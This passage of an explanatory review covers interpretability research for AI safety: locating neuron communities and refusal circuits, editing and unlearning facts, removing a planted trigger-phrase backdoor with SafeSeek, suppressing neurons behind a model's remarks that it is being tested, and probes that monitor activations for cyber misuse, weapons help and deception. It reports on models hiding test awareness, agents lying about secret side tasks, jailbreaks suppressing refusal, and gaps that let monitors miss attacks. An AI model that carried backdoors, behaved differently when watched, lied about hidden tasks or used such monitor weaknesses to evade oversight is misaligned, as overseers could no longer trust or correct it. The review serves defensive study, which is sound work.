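They test each community on another ten million prompts. The measure is KL divergence, which is zero when an intervention leaves the model's predictions for the next token unchanged. If the model was certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.7 means that the token's probability has fallen to about 50%, and 0.2 means that it has fallen to about 82%. A community explains part of a prediction if it passes three tests in the same set of layers:

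1. Removing the community changes the prediction by at least 0.7 (necessity).
2. Removing all the other MLP neurons in those layers, except the "always on" ones, changes it by at most 0.2 (sufficiency).
3. Removing the community as well changes it by at least 0.7 (layer necessity).

The third test is needed because a community would pass the second trivially in layers that don't matter to the prediction.

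### Six neurons for words after "an"

One community of six neurons, one in each of layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel sound after "an". On 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", removing the six gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons changed most predictions little. Keeping only these six neurons and four "always on" neurons, out of the 86,016 in those layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053.

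Shilov and colleagues then tried all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts for which the community had passed the tests. They kept the other MLP neurons in those layers off, except for the "always on" ones.

| Community neurons kept | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
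| Only layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Only layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 recovers most of the effect on its own, but removing it from the full group makes almost no difference. Anyone who removed these neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. The researchers compare the group to a vote in which the members have unequal weight and can partly replace each other.

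Other communities are less redundant. In one that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### What the communities cover

Communities explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts. The figure fell to 8.7% when a single community had to explain at least four layers, and to 3.3% for twelve layers. The best single resolution covered only 5.7%, which means that much of the total depends on pooling several resolutions.

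Each prompt has many chances to count as covered, because the researchers test many communities and, within each, many runs of consecutive layers. A community that spans 15 layers has 120 runs. To measure the effect of chance, they shuffled neurons between communities within each layer in a smaller experiment with one million prompts. The shuffled communities covered 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. Chance and repeated testing could therefore account for a sizeable minority of the coverage.

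None of this is direct evidence about safety. The researchers sorted the communities into eight classes, including common phrases, grammar, formatting and the suppression of particular words, but none is a safety behaviour. The prompts came mainly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, which give a model little reason to refuse. A team could run the same search on a chat model with harmful and harmless requests, but Shilov and colleagues have not done so.

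The method would also probably miss a backdoor. A link requires at least five shared prompts, so a trigger that appears fewer than five times among ten million prompts could not create one. The method also analyses only the last token, so it would miss neurons that respond to a trigger earlier in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues caution that failing to find a community does not show that a behaviour lacks one.

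### A proposed circuit for refusal

*From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) describes a safety circuit in six chat models, in which detection heads respond to a harmful word, safety neurons strengthen the signal, and refusal heads turn it into a refusal.

The researchers select these heads and neurons using 51 pairs of prompts, where the prompts in each pair differ in a word that makes one request harmful. Detection heads are those whose attention from the last token to the differing word is higher in the harmful prompt than in the harmless one. For the other two roles, the researchers calculate a difference-in-means direction from the model's activations while it replies to the harmful and harmless prompts, then choose the heads and neurons whose output pushes furthest in that direction. They keep the top 3% of heads for each role and the top 1% of neurons, or about 31 heads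 per role and 4,600 neurons in Llama-3-8B.

Chu and colleagues look for detection only among attention heads because they argue that a neuron can't compare tokens. This rule partly determines their result, since they could not have found a detection neuron. They also score each component separately and then test whether the groups influence each other, so their "circuit" is closer to three linked groups of components than to a graph with a score for every connection.

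The main causal evidence comes from swapping the detection heads' output between the two prompts of a pair. In five of the six models, swapping in one direction moved the refusal heads' activity 20 to 35% of the way towards its harmless level, and swapping in the other moved it 39 to 71% of the way towards its harmful level. This is good evidence that the detection heads influence the refusal heads, but the researchers did not report the same swap with random heads, so it is unclear how specific the effect is to the detection heads. Disabling the selected parts also weakened refusal, which supports the claim that refusal depends on them as a group.

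The detection heads seem to respond to more than alarming vocabulary. In the three models tested, their signal was about three to four times as strong for harmful prompts as for harmless prompts that sound harmful. Difficult mathematics and exam questions produced an even weaker signal.

Chu and colleagues repeated the selection on five random subsets, each with 80% of the pairs. The Jaccard overlap was 0.79 to 0.97 for refusal heads and 0.72 to 0.91 for safety neurons, depending on the model. These figures are higher than those of Méloux and colleagues, but the test is milder because any two subsets share about 33 of their 41 pairs. Chu and colleagues do not report the overlap for detection heads.

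Llama-3-8B was the exception in the swapping test, with effects of only 0.7% and 18%. Even so, strengthening its detection heads raised the share of safe replies under one automated attack from 72% to 97%. The heads may have acted through a different route in that model, so the improvement does not confirm the circuit's route.

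## Editing and removal: whether the located unit is the best one to change

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found almost no relationship between where a fact seems to be stored in a model and where an edit to it works best. This matters because researchers often locate a behaviour in order to change it, and they usually assume that the place they found is the best place to intervene.

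### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Hase and colleagues studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, already completed correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For "Paris is in France", for example, they added noise to the tokens for "Paris", restored the original MLP activations in five neighbouring layers, and measured how much of the probability of "France" returned. They edited the facts with ROME, which changes one weight matrix in one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer.

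Tracing results barely predicted whether an edit would succeed. For edits to layer 6 (ROME's default), the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, though it should have been positive if tracing showed where to edit. The correlation was close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

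Those percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. ROME's average score was above 96% at eight of the nine layers tested, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The choice of layer probably explains so much mainly because edits to the last layer did worse. But Hase and colleagues also tried four other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Tracing predicted success best when the edit closely imitated the tracing experiment, by making the model give the right answer despite the noise. Even then, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

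An edit can change a model's answer even if it is made somewhere other than where the fact is stored, because every layer adds to the residual stream. Suppose one layer adds 3 units towards "France", and an edit makes another layer add 5 units towards "Italy". The model now answers "Italy", but the first layer's contribution is still there. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the fact is stored, and it may not remove the old information.

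### Unlearning in the right place and in a random one

Unlearning removes particular knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In localized unlearning, researchers select the weights that seem to hold that knowledge and change only those, hoping to protect everything else.

*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods of selecting which parts of a model to change with random selection, and random selection scored higher in both models tested. The experiments tried to make each model forget a tenth of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. Each method selected 10% of the output vectors of MLP neurons. The score measured the whole trade-off between forgetting and retention, with higher scores being better. In Llama-3.1-8B, random vectors scored 0.529 and the three methods scored 0.491 to 0.525. In OLMo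 2 7B, random vectors scored 0.582 and the methods scored 0.508 to 0.542.

One of the three methods originally selected individual weights, and another selected larger modules. Lee and colleagues adapted both methods to score output vectors, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

A second experiment avoids that problem because the researchers chose the location themselves. They first trained a model on the facts it should keep. Next, they taught it the facts to be forgotten while updating only a random 10% of the output vectors, so they knew which weights stored those facts. They then made the model forget them by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

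Knowing the true location made no significant difference (the smallest p-value was 0.31). It gave the better average in 9 of 16 comparisons across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures. With only five runs per condition, the study could have missed a small benefit. But on the trade-off score, the averages for the two locations never differed by more than 0.007, while the choice of unlearning method changed the score by up to 0.2.

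Lee and colleagues conclude that changing different regions of a model can make it unlearn the same knowledge. But a region with a tenth of the MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B contains almost 46,000 neurons, which may be enough to override most of what the rest of the model does. The result might not hold for regions of a few hundred neurons.

### Two replies

One reply is that researchers have been looking for the wrong kind of location. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) distinguish the layers that look up a fact from the later components that turn it into an answer. When a model reads an athlete's name, for example, certain MLP layers add information about the athlete's sport to the residual stream, and later components extract it. Causal tracing measures effects on the final answer, so Guo and colleagues expected it to favour the later components. Editing those could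 block one way of retrieving the fact and leave others open.

To find the lookup layers for facts about athletes, they trained probes at each layer and looked for where accuracy rose fastest. They then edited three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, changing the same number of weights whether they chose the location by lookup, by tracing or at random. They also tested the edited facts with multiple-choice questions, a format they had not used for the edits.

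Editing the parts found by tracing worked no better than updating the whole model, and sometimes worse. Edits to the lookup layers were more robust to changes in question format and did less damage to other abilities. The comparison included randomly chosen MLPs, so the advantage did not come simply from editing MLPs instead of attention. For the facts about athletes, a predictive test guided by an account of how the model recalls facts led to a better location for editing than a causal test of the final answer.

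The other reply is that existing methods never reach the right weights, so their failures are weak evidence of what correct localization would achieve. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted personal details of invented people in known weights of two models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all of them. The unlearning methods then had to remove the details of three groups and keep those of the other three.

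The researchers measured precision as the probability that a method changed a random weight from the target set more than a random weight from outside it, so chance is 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the most precise existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, even though it suppressed the addresses well. The researchers' "oracle", a simple method restricted to the correct weights, scored 0.915. It suppressed the addresses about as well as SimNPO and did less harm to the details the model was supposed to keep.

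A score near chance is less surprising because Boglioni and colleagues planted the details in weights scattered at random through the layers. A method that selects whole layers or modules could not separate these weights from their neighbours, and precision did not improve when the researchers looked only inside the modules that such methods had selected. Details that a model learns in ordinary training may follow its structure more closely, which would make them easier to find, or they may spread over most of the model.

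The main comparison also lacks the control that Lee and colleagues used. The oracle differs from the other methods in both its training objective and its location, but the researchers did not compare it with the same objective applied to an equally large random set of weights. Its good results may therefore be partly due to the objective.

### SafeSeek: neurons, heads or both

These studies each used one main unit. SafeSeek, a method Yu and colleagues published in March 2026, allows a more direct comparison. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give a fixed refusal whenever a prompt began with a certain Latin phrase, then used SafeSeek to remove this backdoor by switching off neurons, attention heads or both.

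SafeSeek gives every unit u an adjustable number z and calculates

m = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The unit is on if m is above 0.5 and off otherwise. An on-off switch has no useful slope, so ordinary training can't adjust it. SafeSeek therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which applies the switch when running the model and uses the slope of m when updating z.

For neurons and for the mixed setting, training adjusts two masks together. One is meant to leave a clean model that ignores the trigger and otherwise behaves as before. The other is meant to leave a small circuit that produces the refusal only when the trigger is present. Training also penalises removing many units from the clean model, keeping many in the circuit, and overlap between the two. It used 100 examples and took about half an hour.

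The table shows the results for the clean model. The "new source" is a different set of questions from the one used in training. "Normal answer" measures word overlap with an ordinary reply to the triggered prompt. The last column shows results for a version without the straight-through estimator.

| Measure (%) | Nothing removed | Neurons | Heads | Heads and neurons | Neurons, failed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
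| Units removed | 0 | 0.42 of neurons | 3.61 of heads | 1.37 of heads, 0.59 of neurons | 0.10 of neurons |
| Triggered refusals, same source | 100 | 0.0 | 6.6 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Triggered refusals, new source | 100 | 0.4 | 14.4 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Normal answer, same source | 2.9 | 52.7 | 63.4 | 74.6 | 0.0 |
| Mathematics | 72.5 | 72.0 | 72.9 | 65.1 | 0.0 |
| General knowledge | 68.8 | 67.2 | 68.1 | 67.5 | 25.9 |

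The best unit to remove depends on the measure. The neuron mask stopped the most refusals, the head mask preserved mathematics best, and the mixed mask did most to restore normal answers. Some of the differences are small. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 256 prompts, which would mean that the neuron mask left one refusal on the new source, the mixed mask left four and the head mask left 37, so only the head mask is clearly worse at stopping refusals. The neuron mask's seven-point lead over the mixed mask in mathematics is also uncertain, because the paper gives a spread of ±4.5 points for the neuron mask's score.

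The comparison is not quite like for like. Yu and colleagues also count neurons outside the MLP, so the neuron mask could change attention too. The head mask could not change the MLPs, which may be why it left more of the backdoor. The researchers also used different penalty settings for each kind of unit, and heads were the only unit for which they did not train the second mask to reproduce the backdoor.

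Yu and colleagues don't report repeating the mask training or testing random masks of the same size. We don't know whether training on another 100 examples would select the same neurons, or how much of the drop in mathematics performance would come from removing a random 14 heads and 0.59% of the neurons. Masking removed other backdoors less completely. When the trigger was a poetic style instead of a fixed phrase, the neuron mask reduced the share of inputs that Llama misclassified from 100% to 15% on the original source and 30% on a new one.

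The failed version scored a perfect 0% on the trigger test because the model had stopped working, and a model that produces nonsense never gives the backdoored answer. It scored zero in mathematics and close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option general knowledge questions. A removal score therefore needs a capability check alongside it. The failed version also removed fewer neurons than the successful mask, so the number of units removed is a poor guide to the damage.

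Such a check should include abilities close to the one removed. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) reports that the unintended losses from unlearning concentrate on examples that the model represents similarly to the deleted ones. After removing the French trigger from Gaperon, for example, a team should test ordinary French as well as mathematics.

SafeSeek's second mask identified a circuit that could produce the triggered refusal by itself and contained about 1.7% of the neurons. Nearly every neuron in this circuit also belongs to the clean model, since the reported overlap between the two was also 1.7% of all neurons. Yu and colleagues interpret this small figure as evidence that the backdoor and ordinary abilities use separate parts, but the overlap is as large as the circuit itself. The neurons that can produce the refusal therefore mostly differ from those whose removal stops it.

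In a separate test, Yu and colleagues retrained only the backdoor circuit, about 2% of the model's parameters, on clean data. This eliminated the triggered refusals and left a mathematics score of 68.4%. A standard fine-tuning method without this restriction also eliminated them and left a score of 68.8%. Localization reduced the number of weights that had to change but did not give a better result. They also applied SafeSeek to ordinary safety training. Disabling the units it selected weakened refusal, which is evidence that refusal depends on them as a group.

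### Neurons that serve two functions

A precise edit can still have side effects if the selected unit affects more than one behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (November 2026) describes such a case. The researchers looked for neurons behind a model's remarks that it might be in a test, such as "perhaps the user is testing me". These remarks matter because a model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is.

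The researchers ranked neurons by activation contrast between sentences containing such a remark and the rest of the same reasoning, then held the top-ranked neurons at their average values from the other sentences. Before the change, 13% to 52% of replies contained a remark, depending on the model and benchmark. Changing 5,000 neurons, or 0.3% of the total, cut that share to at most 1.4%, while changing random neurons from the same layers had little effect. Scores on three general benchmarks showed no large decline, although the researchers used only about 100 questions from each.

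Refusals of harmful requests also fell in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. The researchers estimate that the loss of written remarks that it may be in a test accounts for at most 4 to 10% of this decline. Refusals also fell on questions where the model had made no such remark to begin with.

Another explanation, based on the weights, is that part of a neuron's output vector can point along a direction that promotes refusal. Strong alignment with such a direction was four to six times as common among the selected neurons as among matched random neurons, but only 111 of the top 30,000 neurons were strongly aligned.

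To separate the two functions, the researchers changed the neurons but preserved the refusal part of the MLP's output. If Δ is the change that an intervention makes to this output and r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, they applied

Δ − (Δ · r) r

For example, if the change is (3, 4) and the refusal direction is (1, 0), the model receives a change of (0, 4). The researchers preserved a separate refusal direction for each layer, rather than one for the whole model.

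Preserving the directions restored about half of the lost refusals, and remarks about testing stayed rare. The evidence for this share is weak at 5,000 neurons, where refusals had fallen by only 3 percentage points and the 95% interval for the restored share runs from 0 to 97%. With 10,000 neurons, the refusal rate fell from 59.7% to 54.0%, and preserving the directions raised it to 57.3%, which restored 57% of the loss, with an interval of 35 to 83%.

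A neuron was therefore too coarse a unit for this edit. Its activation is a single number, so changing it alters everything the neuron writes to the stream, while editing along a direction can change part of that output and keep the rest. The separation was incomplete, since much of the loss remained. The refusal directions may have missed part of what drives refusal, or the model may refuse less when it is less aware of being tested. In the second case, restoring all the refusals would hide the difference that evaluators want to measure.

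A smaller edit avoided much of the problem. On another benchmark, changing 1,000 neurons reduced recognition of safety tests from 18.7% to 2.7% of replies. The smaller edit also barely changed refusals on the questions without remarks. Changing 30,000 neurons reduced recognition to 0.3%, a small further reduction for an edit that affected much more of the model.

It is less clear whether the model stopped recognizing tests or only stopped mentioning them. A probe for unspoken awareness gave lower scores after the intervention, even before the model began reasoning. But changing 30,000 random neurons lowered the scores about half as much as the intervention did at that size, so part of the decline came from disturbing the model in general.

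### Whether removal lasts

A behaviour can disappear from a model's replies and return later, either because a redundant mechanism starts producing it or because further training undoes a change that suppressed the behaviour without removing the underlying information.

*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) located weight vectors that encode particular concepts in two language models and tested how unlearning affected them. Existing methods barely changed the vectors but mostly prevented the models from using them. Directly ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made it harder to extract with adversarial prompts.

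Relearning tests measure the same difference through the model's outputs. Guo and colleagues retrained their edited models on the original answers to half of the edited facts, then tested the other half. A model can't infer one athlete's sport from another's, so if the untrained facts come back, the information was probably still in the weights. After edits to the lookup layers, these facts returned more slowly or not at all.

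Boglioni and colleagues trained their models to answer questions about other invented people, then asked up to 200 times about each of the 100 people the models should have forgotten. A single correct disclosure counted as a leak. The oracle leaked the fewest email addresses in both models, while many leaked after the two methods that edit selected parts of the model. But SimNPO did as well as the oracle on phone numbers and driving licences, and one of the methods that usually leaked data leaked no phone numbers in the larger model.

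These results could be compatible with those of Lee and colleagues, who measured forgetting immediately after unlearning. Changing almost any large set of weights may suppress knowledge, but erasing it may require changing the weights that store it. Researchers could settle this by unlearning in the true location and in a random one with the same method, as Lee and colleagues did, and then training both models further.

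Yu and colleagues report no relearning test for their masks, so the 0% for neurons applies only to the model right after removal. A list of units can also go out of date as training continues. In three successive versions of OLMo 3, the final, reinforcement learning stage of training greatly increased the model's remarks about being tested. The number of neurons that responded strongly to such remarks also rose, so anyone who had edited the neurons found in an earlier version would have had to search again.

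Researchers want a safeguard to keep working when one part of it is lost. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that current models lack this protection because refusal often depends on one direction that many jailbreak prompts suppress. Their method finds a direction that refusal relies on, blocks it, and trains the model to refuse without it. It then repeats these steps with all the earlier directions still blocked. The model is also trained on harmless requests at the same time, which discourages it from refusing everything.

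Across five models and six kinds of jailbreak, the attacks' average success rate fell to 1.6%, a reduction of at least 90%. The models still answered 88.5% of harmless requests. In Coalson and Hong's test, the model had to keep refusing while the old directions were unavailable. This tested more than whether the new directions were perpendicular to the old ones, since earlier work on refusal showed that perpendicular directions are not always independent. But jailbreak prompts change only the input, so these results don't show how well the safeguard would survive further training.

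Spreading a safeguard makes it harder to locate, and so harder to check by looking at one direction. If someone may later need to delete information, Boglioni and colleagues suggest confining it to particular weights during training. The developer then knows where the information is and doesn't have to infer its location from the finished model.

### Matching the unit to the task

A team can correct a single fact without knowing where the model stores it. Hase and colleagues' results support trying the edit at several layers on a set of practice facts and using the layer that works best. The old fact may remain in the weights, but this matters little if the model gives the new answer however users are likely to word the question.

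Deleting private or dangerous knowledge is more demanding, because someone may try to recover it. Editing a small set of neurons is a sensible starting point only if further training does not restore the knowledge. If it comes back, the team can widen the edit to the layers that retrieve the information, though this may also remove related knowledge.

Changing a small set of neurons can stop a backdoor that has a known, fixed trigger with little damage to the model, as SafeSeek's neuron mask did. If the search covers only one kind of unit, however, a backdoor that runs through both attention and MLPs can remain in the part the search excludes. Editing a whole layer changes much more than the backdoor, and in the test by Pan and colleagues it destroyed the model's usefulness.

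When the neurons selected for editing also serve a useful function, the simplest remedy is to edit fewer of them. If that leaves too much of the unwanted behaviour, preserving a direction may recover part of the useful function, provided researchers can identify the direction and test it separately.

In each of these cases, a team can enlarge the edit in steps and measure the behaviour on new inputs, the effect on related abilities, and whether the behaviour returns after further training. It should run the same tests on an equal number of random units from the same layers. If editing the random units works just as well, the original edit may still be useful, but its success is not evidence that the team located the behaviour.

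## Monitoring: reading one unit or a pattern across many

A monitor reads a model's activations while the model runs and raises an alarm when they suggest deception, misuse or another unwanted behaviour. The activations must predict the behaviour but need not cause it. The learned feature that detected Gaperon's French trigger perfectly would therefore suit a monitor, even though it is useless for editing.

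A monitor can work just as well when other units carry the same information. Cavus and colleagues found close substitutes for most of their hallucination neurons, which weakens the claim that false answers depend on those neurons in particular, but not the claim that the neurons predict false answers. However, the prediction must hold on new kinds of input. If every harmful example in the training data concerns chemistry, a neuron that responds to chemistry will look like a good detector of harmful requests but will miss a request for help with a cyberattack.

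### Decoding patterns in brain scans

In multivoxel pattern analysis (MVPA), brain imaging researchers train a classifier, called a decoder, to distinguish two conditions using the signals from a group of voxels. Most decoders compute a weighted sum of these signals, as a linear probe does with a network's activations.

The researchers then test the decoder on scans they did not use for training. If it does better than chance, the voxels carry information about the condition.

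Suppose 100 voxels each differ between two conditions by 0.2 standard deviations, and their noise is independent. With 50 trials per condition, the expected t for each voxel is 1, so very few would pass even an uncorrected test. A single voxel would identify the condition on about 54% of trials. A decoder with the best possible weights for all 100 voxels would be right on 84%, and one with weights estimated from those trials would reach about 76% on new trials.

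Unlike a simple average, a decoder also works when some voxels respond more strongly and others more weakly, because it can give them weights of opposite sign.

A decoder trained on the whole brain doesn't show which part supplied the information. In a searchlight analysis, researchers therefore train a separate decoder on each small sphere of voxels and record its accuracy at the sphere's centre. With 3-millimetre voxels, a sphere with a radius of 9 millimetres contains 123 voxels. One very informative voxel can raise decoding accuracy in all 123 spheres that include it, so it may appear on the map as a ball about 20 millimetres wide. As with a significant cluster, a high value means there is information somewhere in the sphere, not necessarily at its centre. The nearest equivalent in a language model is a separate probe on each layer.

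### Why a large weight does not mark an informative unit

Haufe and colleagues showed that a linear decoder's largest weights can be a badly misleading guide to which units carry the information, because the decoder also uses units that help it cancel noise (*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, 2014).

Suppose unit A responds to whether a prompt is harmful, but twice as strongly to whether it is long. Unit B responds only to length. The four kinds of prompt in the table are equally common.

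| Prompt | A | B | A − 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, long | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful, short | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Harmless, long | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Harmless, short | −3 | −1 | −1 |

No threshold on A alone classifies more than three of the four kinds correctly. B has the same average on harmful and harmless prompts, but subtracting 2B from A removes the effect of length. The resulting decoder is always right. B therefore has twice the weight of A in the decoder, although it carries no information about harm.

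A team that used these weights to choose a unit to ablate would start with B. Dropping B from the decoder would reduce the decoder's accuracy to 75%, but this does not show that the network uses B to recognise harmful prompts.

Haufe and colleagues correct the weights by multiplying them by the covariance matrix of the activations. When the decoder outputs a single score, this gives each unit's covariance with that score. In the example, the covariance is 1 for A and 0 for B, so the corrected pattern identifies the right unit. This pattern still supports only a predictive claim, because A may vary with harmfulness without affecting the model's reply.

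The opposite error is also possible, since an informative unit can receive no weight if another unit carries the same information. Tripwire (Zhao et al.) points out that the data don't determine a unique set of weights when there are more neurons than prompts.

### From a few neurons to every layer

Monitors that read only a few neurons can work well on one kind of input and poorly on another. Cavus and colleagues' probe used seven of MedGemma's neurons to detect false answers to biomedical questions, with a balanced accuracy of 89% (the average of its accuracy on true and false answers). For questions typed into a search engine, their method selected two neurons and reached only 53%, where chance is 50%.

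In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) instead read all the activations at one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes in the table without long prompts, then tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. The probes differ mainly in how they combine information across tokens.

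| Monitor | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe, weighted average over all tokens | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
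| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

A probe that averages over all tokens dilutes the signal from a short harmful request. One that uses only the highest-scoring tokens finds every long attack but also flags many harmless prompts. Averaging over ten neighbouring tokens largely avoids both problems. Whether a probe on a given layer makes a useful monitor can therefore depend on how it combines token positions.

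Reading more layers can also help. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Claude Sonnet 4 to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set each probe's threshold so it would refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, then tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get around the safeguards. With a probe on all layers, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, and probes on fewer layers consistently did worse. The all-layer probe nearly matched a text classifier based on a small Claude model, although it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

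This improvement doesn't show that harmfulness has a separate representation in every layer, because an additional layer may help as unit B does, by supplying noise for the probe to subtract.

The evidence for learned features is mixed. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) found that probes on sparse autoencoder features did not consistently outperform probes on the original activations, even with scarce or mislabelled training data. The features that detected Gaperon's trigger well had an easier target, a fixed phrase that the researchers had added to the autoencoder's training data.

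### Detecting deception

Deception is harder to label than a request for weapons, because the same sentence can be a lie from one model and honest from another. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts. Half of the transcripts contained a false statement that the model should have recognised as false, usually because it contradicted something earlier in the text. The probes read six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth.

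The researchers tested the probes on agents that had secret instructions to carry out a second task. After each step, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 in one set of environments and 0.980 in another. The strongest text monitors, which saw the agents' actions but not their reasoning, reached 0.977 and 0.976.

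In the second set, the researchers had to ask specifically about a hidden side task, because broader questions caused false alarms in long episodes. A team that doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect may therefore get worse results.

In another test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was telling the truth. The transcripts had the same structure, so a reader could not tell from the text alone which model was lying. One probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

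A lie detector has little to detect if a model believes the harmful or false things it says. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) describes earlier probes that reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for strategic deception, but notes that misaligned models develop a detectable signal specifically when they have an internal conflict. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports that results also vary with the setting and the type of lie, and warns against treating a probe's score as a direct reading of the model's beliefs.

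### Detecting misuse on new kinds of data

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the activations of a 501-billion-parameter model called Beam. The probe keeps a running summary of the conversation, so each token's score also reflects earlier messages. They set its threshold to flag at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a validation set. On new sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions. Kimi K3, a general language model that read the text, caught 72.7% of harmful passages at the same setting.

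The comparison gives the probe an advantage. A language model judge labelled every passage, and the probe was trained on about a million of those labels, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy. Some of the probe's lead may therefore come from learning how this judge labels passages.

With the same threshold, the probe flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, but 5.7% of harmless single questions about cybersecurity. A false positive rate therefore describes how a monitor performs on one kind of traffic. The probe also caught a smaller share of harmful requests when they were single questions (78.7%). Kimi K3, a text classifier, caught 75.5% of the harmful single questions and flagged only 2.9% of the harmless ones. At false positive rates below 10%, Kimi K3 and two other text classifiers outperformed the probe on single questions.

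The researchers also replayed recorded attacks that had succeeded against Beam. The share of all attempts that succeeded without an alarm fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, though at least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested. The attackers had never faced the probe, so the result doesn't show how well it would resist someone who adapts to it.

Alfano and colleagues also compared probes trained on labels for short passages with probes trained on labels for whole sessions. The passage-trained probes were better at finding the harmful part of a session, while the session-trained probes were better at judging whether a session contained any harm. A team that wants to stop an agent in the middle of a task needs passage-trained probes.

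### How laboratories use monitors

Anthropic and Google both use a probe to decide which conversations need closer inspection. A linear probe needs very little computation because the model has already produced the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter text classifier.

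In Anthropic's system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe reads every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a text classifier. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The researchers ran the system for a month on real traffic, in a shadow deployment that recorded its decisions without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. In about 198,000 attempts to defeat the system, testers found one serious weakness.

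Google has deployed probes for cyber misuse in Gemini, using the findings of Kramár and colleagues. The researchers also tested a probe combined with a text classifier, which ran only when the probe's result was uncertain. The combination cost about a fiftieth as much to run as the classifier alone and made slightly fewer errors, although that difference was within the margin of uncertainty. When they set thresholds, the researchers weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

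These probes detect only the behaviour they were trained for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder, which is not trained to detect a particular behaviour. One language model turns a whole activation vector from the residual stream into a written description, and a second tries to rebuild the vector from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the activation.

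During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model seemed to believe it was in a test but didn't say so. Nobody can check the descriptions directly against the model's beliefs, but they mentioned testing more often for test transcripts than for real user traffic, which is indirect evidence that they are accurate.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) argues that Anthropic's need for monitors that read activations is becoming more urgent because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which leaves less for a text monitor to read. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

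### How a small error rate produces many false alarms

Suppose a service handles one million conversations a day and 100 of them involve misuse. A monitor catches 90% of the misuse and has a false positive rate of 1%. It raises 90 correct alarms, but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless conversations, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. In general, if r is the share of misuse the monitor catches, b the share of conversations that involve misuse and f the false positive rate,

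share of alarms that are correct = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

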